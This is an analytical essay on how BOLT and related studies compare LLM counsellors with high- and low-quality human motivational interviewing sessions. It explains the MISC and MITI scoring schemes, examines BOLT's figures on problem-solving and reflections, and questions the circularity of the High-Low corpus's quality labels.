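# Comparing LLM counsellors with good and bad human therapy sessions: what the comparisons measure and what they miss

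## How the quality of a therapy session is judged from a recording

An LLM counsellor is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instructed to act as a therapist or counsellor. One way to judge it is to compare what it says with what human therapists say in good and bad sessions. This assumes that a model that talks like the therapists in bad sessions probably gives bad therapy. Whether that is true depends largely on how the sessions were judged good or bad. Psychotherapy researchers have worked on judging sessions for decades, and they usually record them and train people to score the recordings.

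### Motivational interviewing

Many of the comparisons use motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling method for people who are in two minds about changing a habit such as smoking or drinking. A 1983 essay first named the method and described the practice of William Miller, a psychologist who treated alcohol problems. The current definition, from a 2023 book by Miller and Stephen Rollnick, is "a particular way of talking with people about change and growth" that aims to strengthen their own motivation (quoted in Tavistock and Portman's *What is motivational interviewing?*). SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), the US government's treatment guide, still uses an older definition that focuses on this ambivalence.

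Motivational interviewing is based on the idea that people are more likely to change when they voice their own reasons for changing than when someone else supplies them. Practitioners call what a client says in favour of change "change talk" and what a client says in favour of staying the same "sustain talk". *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026) describes two accounts of why the method works. On the technical account, the counsellor's behaviour draws out change talk, change talk builds commitment, and commitment leads to action. On the relational account, an empathic counsellor who respects the client's freedom makes the client more open to change, regardless of the exact words used. Gates and colleagues think the evidence supports both.

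In an invented example, a man who smokes a pack a day tells a counsellor that his daughter keeps asking him to stop and he knows he should, but the cigarette after work is the only ten minutes of the day that belongs to him. His statement contains both change talk and sustain talk. The counsellor could reply, "What would it be like at home if you did stop?" This is an open question because he can answer it however he likes, whereas "How many do you smoke a day?" only calls for a number. She could say, "You know you should stop, and you'd miss that cigarette after work." This is a simple reflection, which repeats what he said and adds almost nothing. Or she could say, "You need some time to yourself, and you wish it didn't have to come between you and her." This is a complex reflection because he never said that smoking had come between them. The counsellor is guessing at his meaning, and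 he can agree or correct her.

Finally, she could say, "You could try nicotine gum on the way home." This is advice without permission. The suggestion itself is fine, but he did not ask for it, and the natural reply is a reason why it won't work, which is more sustain talk. An MI counsellor with the same idea would first ask whether he wanted to hear what had helped other people.

### Scoring a recording with MISC or MITI

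Two schemes dominate the scoring of motivational interviewing (MI), and both come from the University of New Mexico. The older, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), dates from 1997. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) recommends going through each recording three times. On the first pass, the coder listens to the whole session and uses seven-point scales to rate the counsellor's acceptance, empathy and general MI "spirit", and how deeply the client explores their own situation. On the second, the coder divides the counsellor's speech into utterances, each a complete thought, and gives each utterance exactly one behaviour code. There are 15 main categories, some with subtypes, such as open and closed questions, simple and complex reflections, and advice with or without permission. On the third, the coder does the same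 for the client's speech and picks out change talk and sustain talk.

The coder then adds reflections, open questions, affirmations, advice given with permission, and a few other codes into a total of MI-consistent responses. Advice without permission, confronting, ordering, warning, and raising concerns uninvited go into the MI-inconsistent total. Coders typically need 40 hours of training before they agree with one another, and Miller and colleagues advise regular group sessions afterwards so that they keep coding in the same way.

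MISC has more than 30 variables, and *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* describes it as labour-intensive and expensive. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is a shorter scheme derived from MISC and is now more widely used. A MITI coder goes through a 20-minute segment once and codes only the counsellor, so MITI omits client change talk, as CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* points out.

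Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, ask the coder for two kinds of judgement. Four global scores, from 1 to 5, record an overall impression of how well the counsellor cultivates change talk, softens sustain talk, works in partnership and shows empathy. The coder starts from 3 and moves up or down. Behaviour counts are plain tallies of questions, reflections and so on. From these the coder works out four summary figures, for which Moyers and colleagues suggest thresholds:

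| Summary figure | How the coder works it out | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational score | Mean of partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical score | Mean of cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | Reflections divided by questions | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a coder counts 12 questions and 18 reflections, 8 of them complex. The ratio of reflections to questions is 1.5 and 44% of the reflections are complex, so the counsellor rates as fair, but not good, on both measures. The coder counts at most one question and one reflection per uninterrupted counsellor turn, however many it contains, and counts the reflection as complex if any part of it is.

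A score below "fair" does not prove that the therapy was bad. Moyers and colleagues say that the thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack normative or validity data, although elsewhere in the manual they judge the evidence sufficient to keep the two thresholds for reflections from earlier versions. They set no thresholds for the totals of MI-adherent and non-adherent behaviour because they lacked data. Gates and colleagues add that in several studies clients talked and behaved as MI theory predicts even though their practitioners fell short of the thresholds. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) scored 34 real sessions by an addiction psychiatrist and found 39% complex reflections, just under "fair", and a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.2, just over it.

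Coders also disagree, more on some measures than on others. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* compared MISC codes from five randomised trials and found that agreement was generally higher on session totals than on single utterances, as one would expect if some disagreements cancel out in the sum. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, a trial that used an earlier version of the MITI, raters agreed so poorly on the five global scores that the researchers dropped them and kept only the counts.

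Raters use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to judge sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. They score 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, from 0 to 6. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) cite a reliability of 0.59 among the human raters in the original study, which is a moderate level of agreement.

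### Adherence, competence, alliance and outcome

A session can be good in several senses, and a score usually measures only some of them. Huang and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how skilfully a therapist carries out a treatment method. They divide it into adherence, which is whether the therapist does what the method prescribes, and competence, which is how well the therapist does it for this client at this moment. The working alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and on the tasks for reaching them. The outcome is what changes for the client afterwards, such as having fewer symptoms or quitting smoking.

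Suppose the smoker from the earlier example mentions that he started again the month his brother died. The counsellor replies, "You started again that month, and now you'd like to stop." She has offered a reflection and no unwanted advice, so a session of such replies would score well on adherence. But she has ignored the death, which is poor competence. He may go home feeling that she wasn't listening, in which case the alliance is weak too. He may still quit smoking because his doctor has shown him an X-ray.

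Measures of quality can similarly disagree when the clients are real people. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) had 106 smokers talk to an LLM counsellor. An automated coder based on MISC classed 98% of the chatbot's utterances as adherent, a higher share than human counsellors reach. But when the smokers rated its empathy on a questionnaire designed for patients to rate clinicians, it scored lower than human counsellors typically do. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Ali and colleagues use confidence as their main measure of effectiveness because earlier research links it to quitting, but it doesn't show whether the smokers actually quit.

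Researchers do not always distinguish between fidelity and competence. In *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use*, raters measured fidelity with a checklist of protocol steps and competence with MITI. Other studies use MITI to measure fidelity. A MITI result reflects both adherence and competence. A counsellor whose reflections often misread the client can still score well on the number of reflections, but the empathy score, which depends on the coder's judgement of skill, drops to about 2.

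### Why researchers turned to transcripts

Privacy is one obstacle to testing an LLM counsellor by letting it treat people and seeing whether they get better. Jha and colleagues needed approval from an ethics committee and written consent from 30 patients to obtain their 34 sessions, and then had to record, transcribe, sometimes translate, and anonymise the sessions. Such data often aren't shared. In *Short-Term Efficacy of a Multi-Modal Intervention Program to Improve Custom-Made Footwear Use*, a trial with people at risk of diabetic foot ulcers, privacy regulations prevent the researchers from sharing any of their MI data.

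Trials are also slow. Researchers have to recruit clients, treat them, and then wait to see, for example, whether a smoker is still off cigarettes six months later. Developers may well have replaced the model by then. Even Jha and colleagues, who had no patients talk to a model, chose their models from a public leaderboard at the end of May 2025 and did not rank them until December.

Huang and colleagues chose simulated patients partly because testing on real ones would repeatedly expose them to models that do not yet work well. Their raters look for failures such as ignoring a crisis, ignoring abuse, and recommending medication. Ali and colleagues did use real smokers, but a second copy of the language model checked each reply before the smoker saw it. If the reply might encourage self-harm, which could include a suggestion to smoke, the system wrote a new one.

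Using transcripts of existing sessions avoids most of these problems. Nobody is in treatment with the model, and researchers can test a new model on the same material as soon as it comes out. BOLT, a framework from the University of Washington, uses this approach.

Miller and colleagues warn coders never to work from a transcript alone, because it leaves out too much of what tone, inflection and pace convey. "So you smoked this weekend" may be a reflection or a rebuke, and a coder can't tell which from the words alone. Transcription therefore removes information from a human therapist's side of the conversation, but not from that of a model that only wrote text.

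### What a reference standard has to satisfy

A reference standard is something whose value people have good grounds to trust, so they can check other measurements against it. For example, a shopkeeper can test a scale with a one-kilogram weight. This works only if somebody established the weight by a better method than the scale, and if others who repeat that method get the same answer. The weight should also be about as heavy as the goods the shopkeeper sells, because a scale that is accurate at one kilogram may be wrong at fifty.

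In MISC training, trainees code transcripts that experts have already scored, and their teachers look at where the two sets of codes differ. Agreement shows that a trainee applies the codes as the experts do, but not whether the counsellor in the transcript helped anyone.

Huang and colleagues asked clinicians with CBT training to rate 116 simulated dialogues. They used the resulting 993 ratings as a standard for an LLM judge, a language model that scores sessions in place of a human rater. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the clinicians reached 0.72 for pacing but only 0.23 for guided discovery, the skill of leading clients to their own conclusions through questions. Ratings with so little agreement are of little use for checking the judge. Huang and colleagues later trained a model with the judge's scores on nine of the 11 skills, leaving out the two on which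 agreement was too low.

When researchers compare an LLM counsellor with good and bad human sessions, those sessions are the reference standard. They should be sorted into good and bad on grounds other than the behaviours the researchers go on to count. If raters called a session good because it was full of reflections, the finding that good sessions are full of reflections is circular. A second expert should sort the sessions in roughly the same way. The sessions should also resemble the conversations the model will have, with clients who have something at stake. And if researchers want to conclude that the model gives bad therapy, in the sense that it fails its clients, "good" and "bad" need some connection with how the human clients fared afterwards, which coders can't hear on the recording.

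## How BOLT compares LLM counsellors with human sessions

Chiu, Sharma, Lin and Althoff of the University of Washington released BOLT ("Behavior Of LLM Therapists") in January 2024 and revised it that November. They told four language models to act as therapists and compared what the models said with what human therapists say in good and bad sessions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion and 13 billion parameters.

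Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often behave like the therapists in low-quality sessions, for example by offering solutions when a client shares an emotion. They added that the models reflect clients' needs and strengths much more than those therapists do. Their figures support the first conclusion for only some behaviours.

### Getting the models to act as therapists

BOLT's prompts imitate ones that people share on Reddit's mental health forums. They tell the model to act as "a professional therapist", give evidence-based therapy, stay in the role, and match the style of the therapist's earlier turns, with small changes for motivational interviewing. BOLT therefore tests roughly what a member of the public would get by typing a few lines into a chatbot, rather than a product a company has built and tuned for therapy.

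The human sessions come from the High-Low corpus, 259 transcripts of public videos, mostly of MI, that other researchers had already sorted into 155 high-quality and 104 low-quality sessions. Chiu and colleagues use the therapists' turns as the standard for comparison and give the models the clients' turns to respond to.

BOLT uses two methods to get responses from a model. In one, single-response simulation, the model reads a real transcript up to a point where the client has just spoken, and writes the next therapist turn. It then reads the human therapist's actual reply and the client's answer, and writes another turn. In one transcript, a smoker is annoyed that their workplace has gone smoke-free. The client says they can quit, and the human therapist asks what makes them so confident. At the same point, GPT-4 praises the client's belief in themselves and suggests nicotine gum or patches,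 deep breathing, and a short walk during breaks. The client never heard these suggestions, so their next words in the transcript answer the human therapist.

In a full-conversation simulation, GPT-4 plays the client. It reads a transcript and acts as the same person talking to a different therapist in a parallel universe, with the same way of speaking, life events and emotions. This simulated client and the LLM counsellor talk for up to 20 turns, about the length of the original sessions. Chiu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how consistent each utterance was with the conversation up to that point, and the average was 2.95 out of 3. The simulated conversations are therefore coherent, but real clients might talk differently.

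The main results pool the turns from both methods. For GPT-4, the paper's supplement lists 3,837 single responses and 1,056 turns from full conversations. The pooled percentages can be reproduced only if the two counts are swapped, so about four in five of GPT-4's turns seem to come from conversations with a simulated client. The mix matters because GPT-4 behaves differently in the two settings. It reflects on the client's strengths in 68.3% of single responses but only 31.1% of conversation turns. It offers solutions in 44.2% of single responses and 61.5% of conversation turns. All four figures are well above those for human therapists, so a different mix would change the size of the gaps but not their direction.

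### Labelling what each turn does

BOLT has 13 codes for therapists. Six are for reflecting something back to the client, with one each for needs, emotions, values, consequences, conflicts and strengths. Three are for open questions, which ask about the client's experiences, invite a different perspective, or ask how the client feels right now. Two are for solutions. "Problem-solving" means offering possible solutions, and "planning" means working out a specific plan with the client. "Normalising" covers sympathising with clients, reassuring them and telling them that their reaction is understandable. "Psychoeducation" means explaining something about psychology or treatment.

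Suppose a client smokes a pack a day and treasures his cigarette after work. BOLT would label "You need some time to yourself" a reflection on needs and "You could try nicotine gum on the way home" problem-solving. The second label would stay the same if the counsellor had first asked whether he wanted a suggestion, because BOLT's definition does not mention permission. MISC, by contrast, classes advice given with permission as consistent with motivational interviewing and advice given without it as inconsistent.

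Six more codes describe the client. Two cover expressing an intention to change or continue an unhealthy behaviour, and are close to change talk and sustain talk. The other four cover sharing a positive emotion, a negative emotion or an experience, and reporting a new insight.

GPT-4 codes each turn. For a therapist's turn, it receives definitions and a few examples and lists every behaviour it finds. For a client's turn, it answers yes or no to each code separately. Chiu and colleagues chose these methods after comparing several on 283 therapist and 91 client utterances that two team members had labelled by hand. Even the best method made many mistakes. A turn can have several codes, unlike an utterance in MISC, so the percentages for one therapist add up to more than 100.

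### What counts as desirable

Chiu and colleagues compare LLM counsellors with human sessions on three measures. Frequency is the share of turns in which a behaviour occurs. Order is the turn at which the behaviour first appears in a conversation. The third, which they call adaptability, is how often a therapist behaviour follows a particular client behaviour, such as problem-solving after the client shares a negative emotion. Pairing the 13 therapist codes with the six client codes gives 78 adaptability comparisons for each model.

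All three use the same rule, which compares the model's figure (*m*) with the figures for high-quality sessions (*h*) and low-quality sessions (*l*). The human average (*a*) is the midpoint between *h* and *l*. A statistical test first checks whether *m* differs from *a* by more than chance would explain, with a strict threshold because there are many comparisons. If not, the result is uncertain. Otherwise, the behaviour is desirable when *m* is on the same side of *a* as *h*, and undesirable when it is on the same side as *l*.

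For problem-solving, the figure is 21.2% in high-quality human sessions (*h*) and 30.5% in low-quality ones (*l*), so the average (*a*) is about 25.9%. GPT-4's figure is 57.8%. This is undesirable under BOLT because it is above the average, as the figure for low-quality sessions is.

The rule is based only on the direction of a difference, not its size. GPT-4 reflects on strengths in 39.1% of its turns, three times as often as therapists in high-quality sessions (12.8%). This counts as desirable because the figure for low-quality sessions is even lower (6.2%). Chiu and colleagues themselves say that such an excess raises concerns.

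The planning result has the same weakness. GPT-4 makes plans in 57.1% of its turns, compared with 16.9% in high-quality sessions and 17.2% in low-quality ones. BOLT classes GPT-4's rate as undesirable because planning is 0.3 percentage points more common in the low-quality sessions. If it were slightly more common in the high-quality sessions instead, the same 57.1% would be classed as desirable. Planning in more than half of turns may well be bad counselling, but these sessions don't provide evidence of that, because planning is almost equally common in the good and bad ones.

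### What the models did more and less often than humans

The frequencies for GPT-4 are as follows.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 | High-quality sessions | Low-quality sessions | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on needs | 40.0% | 26.2% | 20.6% | Desirable |
| Reflection on emotions | 13.8% | 14.6% | 6.3% | Desirable |
| Reflection on values | 5.5% | 6.3% | 3.3% | Uncertain |
| Reflection on consequences | 23.4% | 17.9% | 25.7% | Uncertain |
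| Reflection on conflicts | 5.9% | 8.3% | 5.0% | Uncertain |
| Reflection on strengths | 39.1% | 12.8% | 6.2% | Desirable |
| Question about experiences | 29.8% | 48.9% | 39.1% | Undesirable |
| Question about perspectives | 5.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% | Desirable |
| Question about emotions | 2.2% | 13.3% | 10.1% | Undesirable |
| Problem-solving | 57.8% | 21.2% | 30.5% | Undesirable |
| Planning | 57.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% | Undesirable |
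| Normalising | 45.5% | 17.8% | 23.2% | Undesirable |
| Psychoeducation | 16.4% | 5.2% | 9.9% | Undesirable |

The most consistent finding is that all four models offer solutions more often than therapists do in low-quality sessions. GPT-3.5 offers them in 49.2% of its turns, the larger Llama 2 model in 45.8% and the smaller one in 34.4%. All four models also reflect on needs, emotions and strengths more than human therapists do on average.

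The models differ more in how often they ask questions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each ask about the client's experiences in about 30% of their turns, well below the rate in either high- or low-quality human sessions. The larger Llama 2 does so in 48.2%, almost the same as in high-quality sessions. It also normalises about as often as the average human therapist, whereas GPT-4 does so more than twice as often. Some of these models therefore ask too few questions and reassure too much, but not all language models do.

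After a client shares a negative emotion, GPT-4 reflects the emotion in 27.4% of its turns, the same rate as therapists in high-quality sessions. But it offers a solution in 37.1% of its turns, compared with 12.1% in high-quality sessions and 25.9% in low-quality ones, and asks how the client feels in only 1.6%, compared with 11.8% and 7.5%. GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 also offer solutions more often than the human average at these moments. The smaller Llama 2's difference from that average could be due to chance.

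When clients talk about changing, GPT-4 reflects on their strengths in 44.4% of its turns, compared with 14.1% in high-quality human sessions and 4.5% in low-quality ones. When clients defend staying as they are, GPT-4 asks about their emotions in 0.5% of its turns, compared with 10.5% in high-quality sessions and 7.9% in low-quality ones. It rarely asks what the cigarette after work does for a client, which an MI counsellor might well want to know before saying anything else about it.

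Chiu and colleagues also conclude that the models often follow the order of low-quality sessions, offering solutions too early and reassurance too late. The figures on solutions give this little support. GPT-4 first offers a solution at turn 7.8 on average and human therapists at turn 8.3, but this difference could be due to chance, as could those for the other three models. GPT-4 does begin planning earlier than humans, at turn 9.3 instead of 11.9. However, therapists also begin planning earlier in high-quality sessions than in low-quality ones, at turn 11.5 instead of 12.4, so earlier planning is desirable by BOLT's own rule. The claim about reassurance is better supported, but only for the two Llama 2 models, which first normalise at about turn 9, compared with a human average of 6.9. GPT-4 and both Llama 2 models are also late with psychoeducation.

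### Do the models mostly resemble bad sessions?

The paper's summary table gives the share of comparisons in which each model's behaviour was desirable or undesirable. The remainder were uncertain.

| Model | Frequency: desirable / undesirable | Order: desirable / undesirable | Response to client: desirable / undesirable | Average: desirable / undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.8% / 46.2% | 46.2% / 7.7% | 24.3% / 42.3% | 33.7% / 32.1% |
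| GPT-3.5 | 38.5% / 61.5% | 23.1% / 15.4% | 24.4% / 35.9% | 28.7% / 37.6% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 38.5% / 30.8% | 46.2% / 15.4% | 30.8% / 28.2% | 38.4% / 24.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 30.8% / 30.8% | 30.8% / 23.1% | 23.1% / 20.5% | 28.2% / 24.8% |

These numbers are much more even than one would expect from the conclusion that the models often resemble low-quality therapy. On average, GPT-4 and both Llama 2 models have slightly more desirable results than undesirable ones, and only GPT-3.5 has more undesirable ones. On order, all four models have more desirable results than undesirable ones, which is hard to reconcile with what Chiu and colleagues write about it.

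The averages in the last column give frequency, order and response equal weight, although the first two involve 13 comparisons each and the last involves 78. If each of the 104 comparisons counts equally, GPT-4 has about 40 undesirable results and 29 desirable ones. The larger Llama 2 still has more desirable results than undesirable ones, about 35 to 28. So whether GPT-4 leans towards the good sessions or the bad ones depends on how the results are weighted, and no weighting is obviously correct.

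The results on order are also less reliable than the table suggests. Applying the rule to the turn numbers in the supplement gives five desirable results for GPT-4, where the table implies six. For the smaller Llama 2, it gives two desirable and three undesirable results, where the table implies more desirable than undesirable ones.

A tally also counts a small difference from the average the same as a large one. GPT-4's rate of reflecting on emotions is about three percentage points above the human average and its rate of problem-solving is 32 points above, but each counts as one result. If the large differences matter most, GPT-4 does not closely resemble either group of therapists. It praises the client's strengths in two turns out of five and offers solutions in more than half, which would be unusual in the human sessions.

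### Why the models offer so many solutions

Chiu and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Developers commonly refine language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters usually judge only the next reply, and they want it to be helpful. Someone who asks a chatbot how to sleep better probably wants a list of suggestions. But a therapist is trying to bring about change over several sessions, and a reply that seems unhelpful at the time, such as a question, may serve that aim better. Chiu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which raters preferred replies that seemed empathetic and informative, which would encourage normalising and psychoeducation. They add that these raters typically have no training in therapy.

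The explanation is plausible, but BOLT does not test it. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after this stage of training. The habit might also have come from the large amount of advice on the internet, which models are trained on earlier.

The habit can be changed, whatever its origin. In a separate experiment, Chiu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's instructions asking it to change one behaviour. To reduce problem-solving, for example, they told it to "focus less on offering possible solutions to client's problem". The table shows the share of turns with each behaviour before and after the change.

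| Requested change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2, 70 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | High-quality sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions about experiences | 29.9% → 57.0% | 31.4% → 43.9% | 48.0% → 46.5% | 40.1% → 32.3% | 48.9% |
| Less problem-solving | 47.6% → 26.5% | 40.1% → 39.2% | 34.3% → 20.2% | 28.0% → 12.4% | 21.2% |
| Less normalising | 21.9% → 10.5% | 21.9% → 20.5% | 9.6% → 4.5% | 13.7% → 4.7% | 17.8% |

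Only GPT-4 made all three changes, asking more questions and doing less normalising and problem-solving. GPT-3.5 asked more questions but barely reduced the other two behaviours, while the Llama 2 models reduced them but did not ask more questions. After the changes, GPT-4 asked more questions and normalised less than therapists in high-quality sessions, but it still did more problem-solving. The Llama 2 models already normalised less than those therapists before Chiu and colleagues asked them to do less of it.

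Adding one sentence to GPT-4's instructions nearly halved its problem-solving, so the original figure describes GPT-4 under one particular set of instructions, and a developer could write better ones. Chiu and colleagues reasonably reply that most people who use a chatbot for therapy do not know how to write such instructions or what good therapy involves. BOLT's main figures are more relevant to those people than to a company designing a counselling service.

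### The repeat on HOPE

Chiu and colleagues repeated the analysis on HOPE to see whether their findings held beyond one set of transcripts, and they report highly similar results. HOPE contains 212 transcripts, also from public videos, which another team collected to study what speakers are doing with each utterance in therapy. It includes CBT and other methods as well as MI.

The frequencies for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 support this. With clients from HOPE, GPT-4 offers solutions in 53.4% of its turns and GPT-3.5 in 60.1%, and GPT-4 reflects on strengths in 33.5%. The smaller Llama 2 changes more. Its problem-solving drops from 34.4% to 24.3%, just below the human average, and its questions about experiences rise from 40.7% to 56.6%, above the figure for high-quality sessions.

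The HOPE comparison uses a different set of clients, but its human figures are identical to those from the High-Low corpus. The results therefore show that GPT-4 is just as likely to offer solutions to these clients, but not that a different collection of good and bad sessions would lead to the same verdicts.

Some of the HOPE figures also look like a mistake. In the supplement's breakdown of responses by client behaviour, every percentage for full conversations is zero for all four models, but a different table puts problem-solving at 56.6% of GPT-4's turns in full conversations from HOPE. Pooling the zeros with the results for single responses makes it seem that GPT-4 offers solutions in only 11.1% of its turns after a client shares a negative emotion, less often than human therapists do. The single responses alone give 36.9%, almost the same as the 37.1% in the main analysis. The original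 finding about negative emotions probably holds on HOPE, but the pooled figures can't be used to check it.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and developers have since replaced them several times. Two studies from August 2026 examine newer behaviour with different methods and give some reason to think the pattern has shifted.

Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, sorted the turns of language models and human clinicians into ten therapeutic "moves" in *Move by Move*. They found that the models drastically overuse probing, which usually means asking the client for more detail, and neglect techniques that are common in CBT. In BOLT, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 asked too few questions. Giving the models the moves as tools to call on during the session brought them much closer to the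 clinicians. This fits BOLT's finding that GPT-4's style depends heavily on its set-up.

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) also reports more questions than reflections. Its tests included seven conversations between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and simulated people seeking help. Another language model scored these conversations with MITI and found about one reflection for every four questions, while MITI suggests at least one reflection per question. The scoring model also found premature problem-solving, with an average of one instance per conversation for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

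These numbers are rough because they come from so few conversations. Neither study uses BOLT's codes or the High-Low corpus, so some of the contrast may come from the methods rather than the models. Even in BOLT, the larger Llama 2 asked plenty of questions. Still, the two studies' results on questions go in the same direction, and it would be unwise to assume that a current model shares GPT-4's profile from 2023. There is better evidence that offering solutions too soon is a lasting trait, since models from 2025 also do it.

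### From resembling a bad session to giving bad therapy

Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that BOLT assesses what a therapist does and when, but not how well. It also does not measure whether clients get better or whether a model is safe. All the measures are automatic and no clinician judged the conversations, which saved money and kept untested models away from vulnerable people. The 13 behaviours are a limited selection. The quality labels come from another group's study, although Chiu and colleagues point out that BOLT would work with any other definition of quality, including one based on patient outcomes.

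The BOLT paper says only that the undesirable behaviours "may result in inferior and possibly harmful interactions", and it calls for more research. The conclusion that a model gives bad therapy if it talks like the therapists in bad sessions goes beyond these findings and rests on five premises.

1. **The labels track quality.** The 155 sessions with the high-quality label have to be better therapy than the 104 with the low-quality label. If the labels reflect some other difference between the videos, BOLT's rule rewards models for being on the right side of that difference. BOLT inherits this premise from the earlier study and does not test it.

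2. **The counts are accurate and comparable.** GPT-4 has to recognise each behaviour correctly, and it has to do so equally well in a human therapist's unfinished sentences and a model's tidy paragraphs. The turns also need to be similar enough in length for a percentage of turns to mean the same thing for both, because a longer turn has more room for a suggestion.

3. **The counted behaviours are the ones that matter.** A counsellor could match the high-quality sessions on all 13 behaviours and still fail the client, as the counsellor did who reflected the smoker's wish to stop and ignored his brother's death. Equally, a counsellor could offer many more solutions than usual to clients who had asked for them.

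4. **The simulated sessions show how models treat real clients.** In BOLT, the only client who ever answered an LLM counsellor was GPT-4. A real client who is tired of suggestions can say so or give one-word answers, and a model might respond by changing its approach. A real client might also be in a worse state than anyone in a public video.

5. **Resembling a good session means helping the client.** Even perfect measurements of the right behaviours would only show that a model talks like a good therapist. The same reflection might do less for a client who knows that it comes from a machine, or more for one who is too ashamed to tell a person. BOLT has no information on how any client fared, human or simulated, so it cannot say whether GPT-4's clients would have been better off with fewer solutions.

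## What "high quality", "low quality" and "average" mean in the reference sessions

The first premise is that the quality labels in the High-Low corpus reflect how good the therapy was. Whether this is true depends on where the sessions came from and how they were labelled.

### How the High-Low corpus was made

Researchers can rarely share recordings of real therapy, so Pérez-Rosas, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan looked for public videos of motivational interviewing (MI) for *Analyzing the Quality of Counseling Conversations* (2018). They searched YouTube and Vimeo for good sessions using phrases such as "good MI" and "effective MI", and for bad ones using "bad MI", "the bad counselor" and "how not to do MI". They wanted one counsellor and one client discussing a behaviour change for at least three minutes, with little narration or music. Most of the videos they found were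 demonstrations by MI training services or role-plays by psychology undergraduates, and they lasted 5 to 20 minutes.

The team then checked each video against its caption, using guidelines from the MI literature. A high-quality session had to contain reflective listening, questions, collaboration and support, at least "to some extent". A low-quality session had to be mainly directive, with a counsellor who confronted the client, gave advice without permission and failed to listen. This produced 151 sessions, 72 high quality and 79 low quality. A year later, *What Makes a Good Counselor?* (Pérez-Rosas, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used almost the same method to reach the 259 sessions that BOLT uses.

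The 2019 paper prints an extract from each group, which most people could easily tell apart. In the low-quality extract, a counsellor asks how much the client drinks and whether it is every weekend, then says "can't you think of anything better to do". In the high-quality extract, a counsellor tells a parent who smokes that the last thing they would want is for their daughter to start, and acknowledges that the parent isn't ready to quit yet.

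The team discarded videos that did not fit the criteria, which sharpened the contrast between the two groups. A counsellor who listens well for ten minutes and then lectures may not fit either description, and much real counselling is probably like that. The low-quality sessions are also shorter, with an average of 15 counsellor turns compared with 25 in the high-quality sessions, and less than half as many words. This complicates any measure of when a behaviour first occurs, because short sessions have no late turns.

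The transcripts have errors too. The words come from YouTube's automatic captions, and the team marked by hand who was speaking. In the 2018 paper's example of good counselling, a social worker introduces themselves, and then the client is recorded as saying that a doctor "asked me if I would spend some time with you today", which only the social worker could have said. BOLT's percentages for human therapists come from transcripts like this one, and nobody has reported how many turns are assigned to the wrong speaker.

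### Who decided which sessions were good

The BOLT paper, *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), says its high- and low-quality conversations were "identified by experts in previous studies". *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI-written mental health support, attributes the labels to trained annotators who assessed each session using motivational interviewing (MI) guidelines and MITI codes.

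The 2019 paper gives a more modest account of the labelling. "We manually inspected all the videos," Pérez-Rosas and colleagues write, which means that the research team assigned the labels itself. Three of the four authors worked in computer science. The fourth, Kenneth Resnicow, worked in public health and had helped to run a trial of MI for smokers, so the team had some expertise. But the paper does not say who watched the videos, whether two people ever judged the same one, or how often they agreed.

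The trained annotators were two undergraduates who had learned to use MITI. They counted the questions and reflections in each session, but did not sort the sessions into good and bad. On 20 sessions that both of them coded, their agreement was 0.96 for questions and 0.94 for reflections, where 1 is perfect. These figures are excellent, but they don't show whether a second expert would sort the sessions into good and bad in the same way.

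A second expert would probably agree with at least most of the labels. Someone who posts a video called "how not to do MI" set out to show bad MI and most likely succeeded. The labels are a good record of what each video was meant to show, but it is less clear that they record how good the therapy was. Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* that the labels follow the Michigan team's own criteria and may not always reflect true quality.

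Other researchers still rely on the labels. *Estimating Quality in Therapeutic Conversations* (2025) uses 253 of the sessions to develop an automatic measure of counselling quality. If the labels are inaccurate, this measure will have the same fault as BOLT, and agreement between the two would not show that either is accurate.

### Labels that repeat their own criteria

The Michigan team called a session low quality if the counsellor was directive, gave unwanted advice and listened poorly. Chiu and colleagues then found that therapists in the low-quality sessions offered more solutions and reflected less on clients' needs and emotions. This finding largely follows from the criteria used to label the sessions.

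The circularity affects most of BOLT's 13 therapist codes. Nine of them are reflections or questions, and the team looked for both when judging whether a session was good. Problem-solving overlaps with advice, and psychoeducation with instruction, both of which the 2019 paper lists as marks of low quality.

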